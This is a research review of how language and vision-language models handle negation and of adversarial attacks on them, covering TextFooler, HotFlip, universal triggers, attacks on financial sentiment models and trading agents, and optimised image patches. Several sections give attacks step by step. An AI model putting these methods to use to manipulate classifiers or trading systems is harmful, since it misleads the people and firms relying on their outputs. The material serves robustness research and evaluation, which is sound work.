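Doubts about how well pretrained language models handle negation go back at least to 2020, when Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze's *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* found that they often failed to process it correctly. Zhao and colleagues treat this result as well established. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises two later studies. In 2023, Truong and colleagues tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. They found that larger models were no better at noticing negation than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, unless the models had also been trained to follow instructions. In the same year, García-Ferrero and colleagues assembled about 400,000 sentences and concluded that language models rely on superficial cues. Further training on negation helped but didn't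 fully solve the problem.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test. It uses questions from six existing datasets. PopQA and RippleEdits contain factual questions, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds contain questions that require reasoning, and GQA and PTR contain questions about pictures. A program found the part of each question that asks for the answer and negated it in four ways, using "not", "isn't", "never" and "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?" Everything else, including any picture or supporting document, stayed the same.

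This produced 126,756 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then checked whether each negated question was grammatical and unambiguous, and whether the negation applied to the whole of the original question. It rejected 17% of them. Most of these failed the last check, and 84% of those that did contained "never", which adds a claim about time. The remaining 105,048 pairs form the benchmark, and about half of them are the test set.

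To score each pair, a judge, again GPT-5.6 Luna, first decides whether the model answered the original question correctly, and drops the pair if it didn't. It then decides whether the answer to the negated question means the same as the original answer. If the answer has changed, the judge also decides whether the new one is the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question asks about capitals. The table shows how often each model got the original question right and how often it then changed its answer under negation. It gives the average over all the datasets and separate results for three of them.

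| Model | Original questions right | Answer changed: average | PopQA (facts) | SynthWorlds (reasoning) | GQA (pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 40.8% | 35.0% | 46.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 58.1% | 42.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 68.2% | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 55.4% | 24.5% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 43.3% | 32.2% | text only |
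| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 56.2% | 30.5% | text only |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 55.3% | 31.6% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 66.3% | 34.9% | 73.7% |

Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers that were right at first stayed the same when the question was negated. When an answer did change, the new one was of the right kind 87% to 98% of the time. The two commercial models answered more of the original questions than the open ones, but they were not clearly better at handling "not". Gemma 3 27B, which anyone can download, changed its answer slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 5 and much more often than GPT-5.6 Luna.

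The averages weight each dataset equally, although SynthWorlds has only 840 of the 105,048 pairs and some of the lowest rates. Without it, GPT-5.6 Luna's average rises from 48.0% to 51.3% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 60.3% to 65.3%, so the overall results are similar.

Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident the open models had been in an answer, the more likely they were to repeat it when the question was negated. We would expect the opposite if the models used their knowledge of the right answer to rule it out. The models also tended to give the same replacement answers to many negated questions of the same type. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset compared, they repeated the original answer more often when it was one of these common replacements. The researchers also traced the failures inside several open models and retrained one of them to reduce the errors.

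### Would anyone ask what is not the capital of Spain?

"What is not the capital of Spain?" has an almost unlimited number of correct answers, and it is hard to think of a reason to ask it except as a trick. Someone who received it in a message might well assume a mistake and reply "Madrid". "What is by no means the capital of India?" is even stranger. The benchmark's checks don't address this strangeness, because the judge was told to assess grammar and not to penalise unusual questions. Three of the researchers applied the same criteria to a sample of 240, but they did not ask people to answer the negated questions, so we don't know how often a person would have said "Madrid".

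If the question is taken literally, repeating the original answer is always wrong in this test. But the model may sometimes repeat it because it guesses that the questioner didn't mean "not", rather than because it fails to process the word. Such guesses are unlikely to explain every repetition, because a model correcting an apparent slip would have no obvious reason to do so more often when the original answer was also its preferred replacement.

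It is also unclear whether the models could reason before answering. A model that writes out "the capital is Madrid, so I need a different city" may catch a mistake it would make if it had to answer at once. Yoon and colleagues do not report the prompt they used or the reasoning settings of the commercial models. For several of the open models, they measured the probability of each answer directly after the question, which suggests that those models answered immediately. The figures for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 may or may not reflect how those two models behave when they can reason first.

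GPT-5.6 Luna also filtered the questions, took the test and graded every model's answers, including its own. The researchers regraded a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers by hand and agreed with 98% of Luna's decisions about repetition. Gemma's grades are therefore probably sound, but the researchers report no such check on Luna's own answers.

The judge never checked whether a changed answer was true. For example, if a person has two occupations, a model could name one when asked what the person's occupation is and the other when asked what the occupation is not. It would get credit for changing its answer even though the second answer is false. The change rates are therefore upper limits on how often the models answered the negated questions correctly.

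None of these rates can replace a sentiment test. A sentiment classifier that detects "not" has only one other label to choose, while a model that detects "not" in a question about capitals must reject the answer it learned and choose from many others. A model could do poorly on the questions about capitals and still label "The film was not good" correctly every time.

### Negated recommendations

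Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested negation in questions with only two possible answers. They gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas and asked each model 30 times whether it agreed or disagreed with a proposal, which they worded in four ways. In one dilemma, a repairman's family can't afford his daughter's surgery, and he knows of a shop that would be easy to rob.

Elkins and Chun report that eight small open models, with roughly one to seven billion parameters, endorsed the act in question 29% of the time under plain "should" wording, 80% under "should not", and 97% under another negated wording. They take this as a sign that the models attend to phrases like "rob the store" and ignore the "not".

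That reading depends on the scoring, which counts "disagree" as an endorsement whenever the proposal is negated. A model that disagrees with "They should not rob the store" is scored as favouring robbery. Converting the scores back into the models' answers gives a different pattern. The table shows how often each group said "disagree", averaged over all the dilemmas.

| Proposal, in the robbery example | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
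|---|---|---|---|
| "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery" | 71% | 75% | 69% |
| "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery" | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store" | 54% | 66% | 66% |
| "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store" | 97% | 61% | 49% |

The small models mostly said "disagree" whatever the wording. A model that ignored "not" would do this on the first two proposals, but so would a model with a general lean towards "disagree", and the audit's results don't distinguish the two. Elkins and Chun measure inconsistency by subtracting a model's lowest endorsement rate from its highest. OLMo 3 7B scored 1.00, the maximum, which a model that always answered "disagree" would also score. The audit had no control that asked the same models to agree or disagree with uncontroversial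 statements, which would have exposed such a lean.

The small models agreed with the third proposal 46% of the time and with the fourth only 3%. They can't simply have ignored the "not", because then the two rates would have been similar. The fourth proposal also isn't a plain negation of the first. Someone who opposes robbery could still reject the statement that parents should not save their daughter, and the scoring would count that person as endorsing the robbery.

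Even the first two proposals are not strict opposites. A person who thinks an act is permissible but not required can disagree both that people should do it and that they should not do it. This position is reasonable in dilemmas that Elkins and Chun chose for their moral ambiguity, but the scoring treats it as a contradiction.

The commercial models did respond to "not". The Chinese models disagreed with "should" sentences 69% of the time and with "should not" sentences 27% of the time, close to the 31% that perfect consistency would require. The US models were less consistent, disagreeing 75% and 40% of the time, when the 40% should have been 25%. Opposite errors can cancel out in averages over many models, and individual scores on the inconsistency measure ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

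The audit also provides evidence on the question of reasoning, which Yoon and colleagues leave open. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.23 for inconsistency, compared with 0.48 for the version that doesn't. Other model families gained less, and in some dilemmas reasoning made the results worse. The prompt asked every model to give its decision before its explanation, so models without a separate reasoning stage gave a decision before writing any argument.

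### Negation in descriptions of images

Tests of vision-language models pair an image with text in which "no" or "not" has been inserted. Many of them use CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space and learns to place each image near its own caption. It chooses a caption for a photograph by finding the one whose vector is closest to the photograph's.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a set of about 79,000 examples covering photographs, videos and medical scans. In one task, a model must pick the correct description of an image from four options. The correct option may describe what is in the image ("This image includes a dog"), what is missing from it ("This image does not include a cat"), or both. Most CLIP-type models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best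 result was 39%.

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of description. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right description was an affirmation, but only 3% when it was a denial. Guessing would have done much better than 3%, so something must have drawn the model to the wrong options. Alhamoud and colleagues found that the models often chose sentences that denied something plainly visible. If "not" has little effect on a model's choice, "This image does not include a dog" is a good match for a picture of a dog. Larger versions of CLIP, up to seven times the size, did no better.

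These are invariance failures, in which the model treats a denial like the affirmation it reverses. The same weakness can produce the opposite fault in NegBench's other task, where the model must find an image that fits a description. For photographs in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the researchers took an existing caption and added a clause such as "There is no dog in the image", choosing an object that was in fact absent. The correct image stayed the same, so the added clause should have made no difference. But the share of searches that returned this image in the top five results fell by about 7 to 8 percentage points for three versions of CLIP. These lost matches count as sensitivity failures. A plausible cause is that the word "dog" makes the model favor pictures of dogs whether or not "no" comes before it.

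A harder version uses 10,000 pairs of nearly identical computer-generated images, in which one image contains a certain object and the other doesn't, so the description can be true of one and false of the other. The drop was larger here, at 23 points for NegCLIP, a variant trained to be more sensitive to sentence structure, and 18 points for ConCLIP, which was trained specifically on negation.

Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, object that NegBench scores these searches by counting only one image as correct for each description, although several others may fit equally well. For example, "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight" is true of many photographs in COCO. They rescored the searches by asking another model, Qwen3-VL, whether each retrieved image showed the right scene and, separately, whether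 it contained the excluded object. Neither question requires the model to process a negation.

CLIP's first choice was correct for 24% of the descriptions by NegBench's labels and 40% by the judge's answers, so the benchmark's scoring makes CLIP look considerably worse than it is. The judge's answers also separate errors about the scene from errors about the excluded object. CLIP's first choice showed the right scene for 47% of the descriptions, and the excluded object was absent in about 85% of those cases. But this is weak evidence that CLIP understood the "no", since most photographs lack any particular object.

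Scoring is harder when the model has to write the description. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, collected 12,118 images of hazards, with captions that list only what is missing, such as the guard on an angle grinder. They point out that the usual automatic scores, which count the words that two captions share, fail when one missing negative word reverses the meaning. Their task also differs from the tests above because the model must notice an absence unprompted, and it could fail at that while responding well to an inserted "not".

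Multiple-choice questions avoid both scoring problems. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to insert negations into 7,379 questions about images, and gave 20 models two possible answers to each. "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?", with the author and one other name as the options. Only one option is right, so the model doesn't have to pick from an unlimited list. The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand, and GPT-4o had negated 97 correctly.

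The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, answered 92.2% of the original questions correctly but only 72.7% of the negated ones. On average, the models lost 29.7 points. A small calculation turns these scores into a rough estimate of how often a model takes account of "not". Let a be its accuracy on the original questions and p the probability that it takes account of the negation. If it does, it is right whenever it knows the original answer. If it doesn't, it is right only when it has the original answer wrong. Its accuracy on the negated questions is then:

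p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − a)

For Qwen2-VL-72B, a is 0.922 and the result is 0.727, which gives a p of about 0.77. By this estimate, the model missed the "not" in roughly a quarter of the questions. The estimate is approximate because the formula assumes that a model is equally likely to miss the "not" in easy and hard questions.

The formula also shows how a better model can get a worse score. If p is below one half, every gain in a lowers the accuracy on negated questions. With p at 0.3, for example, raising a from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces that accuracy from 46% to 34%, because the model has learned more of the answers that it should now reject. The score recovers only when p rises as well. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this dip and recovery in some model families as the models grew, and they explain it in much the same way. A model that has learned a great deal can therefore score low on negated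 questions, and ranking models by that score alone may put them in the wrong order.

The researchers prompted the models to reply directly with the letter of an option, so these results are for answers given without written reasoning. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers also answered 100 of the negated questions themselves and got 89 right. They attributed nine of their errors to a lack of specialist knowledge and the other two to faulty questions, so they never missed a "not". But they had built the test and knew that every question was negated.

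## Attacks that search for wording that changes a model's answer

In an attack search, a program tries one edit after another until the model's answer changes, whereas in a paired test the experimenter chooses the edit in advance. The edits are supposed to leave the true label unchanged, so a successful search produces a sensitivity failure. A paired test estimates how often a model fails on one kind of edit, but a search needs only one edit that works, so its success rate depends on how many edits the program may try and how strictly it screens them for changes of meaning.

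### Swapping words until the answer changes

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), became a standard baseline for later attacks. It needs the target model's confidence scores but not its parameters. One of the reviews they attacked reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The classifier correctly labelled it negative. The program then works as follows:

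1. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the model's confidence in "negative" falls. The influence of a word w is F(X) − F(X without w), where F is the model's score for the correct label. If a deletion changes the answer by itself, the program also adds the rise in the other label's score. It leaves out function words such as "the" and "none", because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.
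2. It takes the most influential word, say "contrived", and collects up to 50 words with similar vectors. These vectors come from a set that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
3. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate model to score how similar the new sentence is to the old one. Candidates that score too low are out.
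4. It runs the surviving versions through the classifier. If any of them changes the answer, the program keeps the one with the highest similarity score and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

In this case the search ended with "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." The classifier, an LSTM (an older type of network), labelled this sentence positive.

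BERT was only slightly more resistant than the older networks. Its accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 95.6% to 6.8% according to the paper's text, or from 97.0% to 6.6% according to the table of results. On average, the program replaced 13.9% of the words in a review, or about 21 in one of typical length, and queried BERT 827 times. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the ranking step. On one-sentence film reviews, the full attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, but when the program chose the same proportion of words at random, accuracy was still 68.3%.

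Jin and colleagues also had two people label a mixture of original and altered film reviews, and the labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time. The sample was 100 sentences from the attack on the LSTM. Nobody checked the Yelp reviews behind the well-known figure for BERT, which are much longer and contain many more replacements.

### Gradients and universal triggers

An attacker who has the model's parameters can search with fewer queries. Although characters can't change gradually, a gradient can still suggest which replacement to try. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represented each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. The gradient of the cost J with respect to that row has an entry for every character in the alphabet, including those that don't appear in the text. Replacing character a with character b changes one entry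 from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the cost is:

∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every position and every replacement. Testing every replacement directly in a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take about 14,000 runs of the model. The estimate is rough because it treats the model as linear, even though replacing a character isn't a small change. HotFlip therefore keeps several promising sequences of edits and recomputes the gradient after each step.

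This attack succeeded on 98% of attempts against a news classifier that reads text character by character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier move a story about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. Human accuracy was only about two points lower on the altered stories than on the originals, so these were mostly genuine sensitivity failures. For whole-word changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only one or two replacements per sentence, each close in meaning to the original word and the same part of speech. They found only 41 adversarial examples within those limits, 2% of the film reviews that their classifier had labelled correctly.

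Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted the method to find a short phrase that works on many inputs. Their program starts with a filler such as "the the the" at the front of each text. It averages the gradient over a batch of texts, replaces words to push the model towards a chosen answer, and repeats with new batches. Once the attacker has computed the phrase, anyone can paste it into a new text without access to the model. An attacker can similarly reuse an image patch in scenes that were not part of the original computation.

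Their best-known trigger is "zoning tapping fiennes". Placed in front of positive film reviews, it cut an LSTM classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The program could not use words with an obvious sentiment, such as "terrible". A single word cut accuracy to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. Triggers also worked on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. One trigger, found using the smallest version, made both that version and a larger one produce racist text.

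The phrases are usually gibberish, which makes them easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the gibberish to the search updating each word separately, and notes that later researchers generated the words together to get more natural phrases.

One of the most effective triggers was the negative word "nobody". Wallace and colleagues put it in front of the second sentence in pairs where that sentence followed from the first, and one model then judged 99.43% of these pairs to be contradictions. They link such triggers to known biases in the training data, where certain words strongly predict the answer. These models were therefore too sensitive to a negative word, whereas many of those in the paired tests were not sensitive enough. However, it is doubtful whether the true label stayed the same after "nobody" was added. "Nobody the boys are washing their hands" is ungrammatical,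 and a reader who tried to make sense of it might well call it a contradiction too. But "championship", which is not a negative word, was almost as damaging, so a reasonable reading of "nobody" can't explain all the models' errors.

### The dispute over meaning

Most of these results depend on the edit leaving the true label unchanged. Hauser, Meng and colleagues argued in *BERT is Robust!* (2021) that word-substitution attacks succeed mostly by giving the model bad text. They ran TextFooler and three similar programs against BERT on news stories and short Yelp reviews, and estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve the text's meaning.

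To get this figure, the researchers showed crowd workers 100 replacements from each program, each in a fragment of about 11 words rather than in the whole review. The workers rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, that the change preserved the fragment's meaning. The researchers accepted a replacement if its average score was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). TextFooler did best of the four programs, with 24% of its replacements accepted, and BAE did worst, with 3%.

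Hauser and colleagues then counted an attack as valid only if every replacement in it was acceptable, and treated the replacements as independent. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) the share of attacks that change i words, the share of valid attacks is:

Σ p(i) · qⁱ

With q at 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two words the chance is about 6%, and with three it is just over 1%. The average chance across all successful attacks was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

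The 4% estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. If some reviews are easy to reword and others hard, good replacements would cluster together. In the extreme case, 24% of the reviews would contain only good replacements and the rest only bad ones. The word ratings would be the same, but 24% of the attacks would be valid. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is, if anything, too high, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes than a text with one. Ratings of complete reviews would show which effect is larger.

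A change of wording can also alter a review's meaning without changing its correct label. "Engineered circumstances" is not quite what the critic meant by "contrived situations", and a strict reader could reject the change. But the review still says that the characters are estranged from reality, so it is still negative, and a model that calls it positive is wrong. The 96% to 99% figure is therefore not the share of attacks that changed the true label. It is compatible with the finding by Jin and colleagues that people gave 92% of altered film reviews the same sentiment as the originals. Many attacked reviews are probably poor paraphrases that still expose real errors.

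The more damaging finding is that TextFooler's similarity check compares each new version of a text with the version just before it, not with the original. A review can therefore drift far from the original in small steps that each pass the check. Hauser and colleagues corrected this and then tightened the limits. The table shows how often TextFooler still succeeded against BERT with no defence.

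| Version of TextFooler | News stories | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Compared with the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Also requiring word similarity of 0.7 and sentence similarity of 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Also requiring word similarity of 0.8 and sentence similarity of 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Correcting the comparison alone removed nearly half of the successes on Yelp and more than two thirds of those on news. A 2020 study by John Morris and colleagues, cited in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021), had found a similar effect, with stricter limits on meaning and grammar cutting attack success by more than 70 percentage points. BERT was therefore much more robust than the original headline result suggested. But one short review in nine is still a high failure rate for changes this small,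 and a similarity score does not guarantee that the remaining examples are sound.

Xu and colleagues instead tuned each attack to roughly the same success rate and then compared the quality of the text. In a check of their own best version on development data, the sentiment agreed with the original in 68% of cases, reversed in 2% and was unclear in 30%. If that pattern is typical, attacks more often leave the text without a clear label than reverse its meaning.

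These attacks stayed in use after the objection, and how to judge them remained unsettled. Three years later, *Semantic Stealth* (Roa, Mahbub and colleagues, 2024) still reported that human evaluators had found TextFooler's examples similar to the originals.

### Text "patches" written by a language model

Roa and colleagues tried to replace gibberish triggers with readable text. They used a language model to paraphrase a film review and attached the paraphrase to the review as a "patch". At each step, the language model generated several likely next words or word fragments, and the program chose the one that most increased the error of the target, a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. Unlike a universal trigger, each patch is made for a single review.

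Some of the results are clear sensitivity failures. In one, a patch for an enthusiastic review of an Errol Flynn film praised his "unsurpassable acting" and the "breathtaking climactic ending", but the classifier changed its answer to negative.

When the program could choose among the 20 likeliest continuations at each step, it succeeded on 79.6% of positive reviews and 85.2% of negative ones, but many patches contained broken or misspelled words. Allowing only continuations above a set probability made the text more readable but lowered the success rates to 16.2% and 45.4%.

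The researchers then ran the successful patches through VADER, a tool that rates sentiment using word lists and rules. Under the stricter rule, 44.4% of the patches for positive reviews kept the original sentiment or were neutral, compared with 13.7% for negative reviews. Multiplying these shares by the attack success rates shows that attacks both worked and passed this check for about 7% of positive reviews and 6% of negative ones. VADER is crude, but the gap between the 45.4% success rate on negative reviews and 6% is too large to ignore. In many of the successful attacks that failed the check, the program had added praise to a hostile review, and a person might also have hesitated over the label.

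### Attacks on financial sentiment models

Financial firms use sentiment models to turn news and company reports into trading signals, which gives people a reason to manipulate the wording. The simplest of these models count positive and negative keywords. *Sentiment Spin* (2023) used GPT-3 to reword sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, which people had labelled by sentiment. The rewordings fooled keyword methods on nearly 99% of the negative sentences.

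*Battle of Transformers* (Leippold and Turetken, 2024) tests an attack on FinBERT and FinGPT, two language models adapted to finance. A Substack article by tommijohnsen, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the later published version. GPT-4o wrote 25 paraphrases of each sentence, and the program gave higher scores to those that were close to the original in GPT-4o's representations but far from it in the target model's. FinBERT's accuracy on the PhraseBank fell from 97.2% to 71.0%, and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%, although both models had been trained on that collection. On two other datasets, about half of FinBERT's answers changed. The article calls the attack black-box, while the paper's abstract calls it white-box. White-box seems more accurate, since the scoring uses the target model's internal representations.

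GPT-4o also checked that the sentiment had stayed the same, so the same model wrote and approved the rewordings. The printed examples are still persuasive. In one, a sentence saying that operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million was reworded to say that it "increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million", and the model's answer changed from positive to neutral. In another, replacing "narrowed" with "fell" in a sentence about a loss changed FinBERT's answer from positive to negative. A falling loss is good news, but the model seems to have reacted to "fell" alone. The article concludes that such models depend on directional words like "rose" and "up". That fits the second example better than the first, where the rewording still contains "increased" and "up".

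*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, AAAI, 2026) reports the highest success rate. Its program, ChameleonAttack, adds a suffix to a text instead of rewording it. The program first represents each position in the suffix as a weighted mixture of words, so that it can follow gradients smoothly, and gradually forces each mixture towards a single word. The resulting suffix is effective but unreadable, so a language model, T5, then turns it into fluent text.

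The 93.4% in the abstract is the highest single result, for FinBERT on positive tweets. FinBERT's other rates were at least 91.3%, and RoBERTa's were about 85%. The evidence that the altered texts kept their meaning is weak. The researchers measured this by comparing vectors of the original and altered texts, and they used a language model to rate how natural the texts sounded. They report no ratings by people, although they conclude that the examples are imperceptible to human evaluators. A high vector similarity doesn't rule out a change of sentiment. For example, if the added text says that profits are about to collapse, the altered tweet may still share its subject and many of its words with the original, but the model would be right to change its answer. The 93.4% should therefore be read as an upper limit on the rate of real failures.

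The result also can't be compared directly with earlier rates. In the same experiments, TextFooler succeeded against BERT only about 9% to 12% of the time, whereas Hauser and colleagues recorded 85% to 90% with the released version. The datasets differed, and the settings may have too.

Liu and colleagues also attacked financial agents built on general-purpose models. The accuracy of one agent fell from 89% to 36% with Qwen3-8B and from 77% to 30% with Llama 3.1-8B. The paper lists these percentage-point drops as success rates of 53% and 48%, but relative to the original accuracy, both losses are about 60%. Both models are small by current standards, and the attack needs access to a model's parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the leading commercial systems.

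*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026) tests FinBERT, FinGPT, FinLLaMA and six general-purpose models in a simulated trading system. One attack replaces letters in a company's name with identical-looking characters so that the model fails to recognise the stock. Another adds hidden text that changes how the model judges the headline's sentiment. A person sees the same headline, so its meaning isn't in dispute and the true label stays the same by design. But these attacks test how a system reads characters and hidden text, not whether it understands a paraphrase.

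### Distractor sentences with "not"

In question answering, an attacker can keep the true label fixed more cleanly by leaving the question and passage intact and adding a sentence that resembles an answer but doesn't provide one. Robin Jia and Percy Liang introduced this method in 2017. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023), Tran, Do and colleagues made a version that uses the word "not". This version follows a fixed rule instead of searching for wording, but like the attacks above, it tries to change an answer that should stay the same.

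In one example, the question is which choice is "typically left independent" to maintain a level of abstraction, and the answer in the passage is "encoding". The researchers added a sentence saying that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". The added sentence is clumsy English, but it doesn't answer the question, so the correct answer is still "encoding".

The models tested were BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a variant of BERT that learns to predict whole phrases. All three had trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages in which some questions have no answer. The added sentence cut their F1 scores by 57 to 61 points out of 100. F1 measures the overlap between the words of a model's answer and those of the correct one.

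A model that ignored the "not" would tend to answer "base64". On 18% to 23% of all the questions, the models did switch from a correct answer to a different, wrong one. But on 38% to 45%, they switched to saying that the question had no answer, compared with only 15% to 21% when the distractors used antonyms or other changed words instead of "not". So in most of these failures, the models seem to have detected that the added sentence contradicted the question and then disregarded the rest of the passage, rather than ignored the "not".

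Tran and colleagues blame the training data. The people who wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 made them look very similar to answerable ones. A model can therefore do well by finding the sentence that best matches the question and answering "no answer" if some detail conflicts. Tran and Kretchmar (2024) tested this explanation in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* by changing the training. The table gives the average F1 for the same three models on answerable questions.

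| Training | No added sentence | Distractor with changed words | Distractor with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, ordinary method | 83.3 | 55.4 | 29.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0, new cost function only | 80.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0, new cost function and second answers | 78.4 | 68.5 | 62.0 |
| Unanswerable questions written independently of the passage | 86.2 | 65.5 | 42.8 |

In the third row, about a fifth of the answerable questions were given a second, artificial answer elsewhere in the passage. The models could then no longer rely on a single matching sentence to settle the question, and they lost 16 points to the "not" distractor instead of 54. The new cost function alone gave no protection. In the last row, the unanswerable questions did not imitate answerable ones, and the models were less vulnerable even with ordinary training. Both comparisons support the idea that the models had learned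 a shortcut from SQuAD 2.0. Together, the new cost function and the second answers lowered scores on unaltered passages by about five points, but raised them by as much on questions that really had no answer.

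## Digital tests of optimised image patches

Like the universal triggers that Wallace and colleagues found for text, an adversarial patch can work on inputs the attacker has never seen. In digital tests, a program pastes the patch into image files, so researchers can try it on thousands of pictures and control its size and position exactly.

### How a program computes a patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. The attacker picks a target answer ŷ, such as "toaster", and looks for the patch p̂ that satisfies:

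p̂ = arg maxₚ E [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ], with x, l and t drawn at random from X, L and T

- **p** is the patch, a block of pixels that can have any shape and any colours.
- **x** is a photograph from a training set X.
- **l** is a location in the photograph, from the set of permitted locations L.
- **t** is a transformation of the patch, meaning a scale and an angle, from the permitted set T.
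- **A(p, x, l, t)** is the picture that results when the program transforms the patch by t and pastes it into x at l. The patch completely replaces the pixels underneath.
- **Pr(ŷ | …)** is the probability that the classifier gives to the target answer for that picture.
- **E** is the average over the random draws, and **arg max** picks the patch for which that average is highest.

One round of the computation goes as follows:

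1. The program draws a photograph, a location, a scale and an angle. Say it draws a picture of a dog, a spot near the lower left corner, a fifth of the picture's width, and a tilt of 10 degrees.
2. It resizes and tilts the current patch and pastes it in.
3. It runs the classifier on the result and reads off the log probability of "toaster".
4. It computes the gradient of that number with respect to the patch's pixels, working back through the tilting and resizing, and changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it.
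5. It starts again with new random draws.

The photographs and the classifier's parameters stay fixed throughout, and only the patch changes.

Averaging over photographs makes the patch universal. If the program used one photograph, it could find a pattern that worked only with that background. With a new photograph in every round, a change to the patch persists only if it helps in most scenes. The logarithm strengthens this effect because it heavily penalises complete failures. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.99 in half the scenes and 0.01 in the other half, while another gives it 0.5 in every scene. The average probability is the same, but the average logarithm is −2.31 for the first patch and −0.69 for the second, so the second patch scores higher.

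Averaging over positions, scales and angles similarly makes the patch less dependent on its placement. Brown and colleagues took this idea from Anish Athalye and colleagues, who had used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that networks classified as a rifle from different angles. Earlier researchers had also found single edits that worked across many images, but those edits changed every pixel.

### Patch size and the toaster control

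Brown and colleagues attacked five networks trained on ImageNet: Inception v3, ResNet50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They computed one kind of patch on a single network and tested it on that network. They computed another on all five together and averaged its success over the five. For the black-box test, they computed a patch on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster. They tested each patch size on 400 random photographs, with the patch at a random position in each. With 400 photographs, chance can shift a success rate near 50% by about five percentage points either way.

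Brown and colleagues plot success against the share of the picture that the patch covers, but don't state the values. The optimised patches did far better than the picture of a toaster. But a patch needs a lot of space to work reliably in any scene, at any position and on a network that the attacker has not used. They contrast this with an attack by Jiawei Su and colleagues that fooled a network on most images by changing one pixel of a 32 × 32 picture, or 0.1% of its area. That attack was easier because Su and colleagues had access to the network, computed a new edit for each picture and counted any wrong answer as a success.

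The black-box test is limited by how much the networks have in common. VGG16 and VGG19 are versions of the same design with different depths, and all five networks learned from the same photographs. A patch that transfers among them might not transfer to a model with different training data.

Brown and colleagues found that a printed copy of the patch worked. They also disguised the patch by penalising differences from a tie-dye pattern and cutting it into the shape of a peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness. They argue that an attacker may not need a disguise, because many systems run without anyone checking the inputs, and a person who noticed the patch might take it for art.

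### Is the patch just more salient than real objects?

Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how classification tasks are set up. A photograph may show several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so a network must learn to pick out the most salient object. In their view, the patch works because it is much more salient to the network than any real object.

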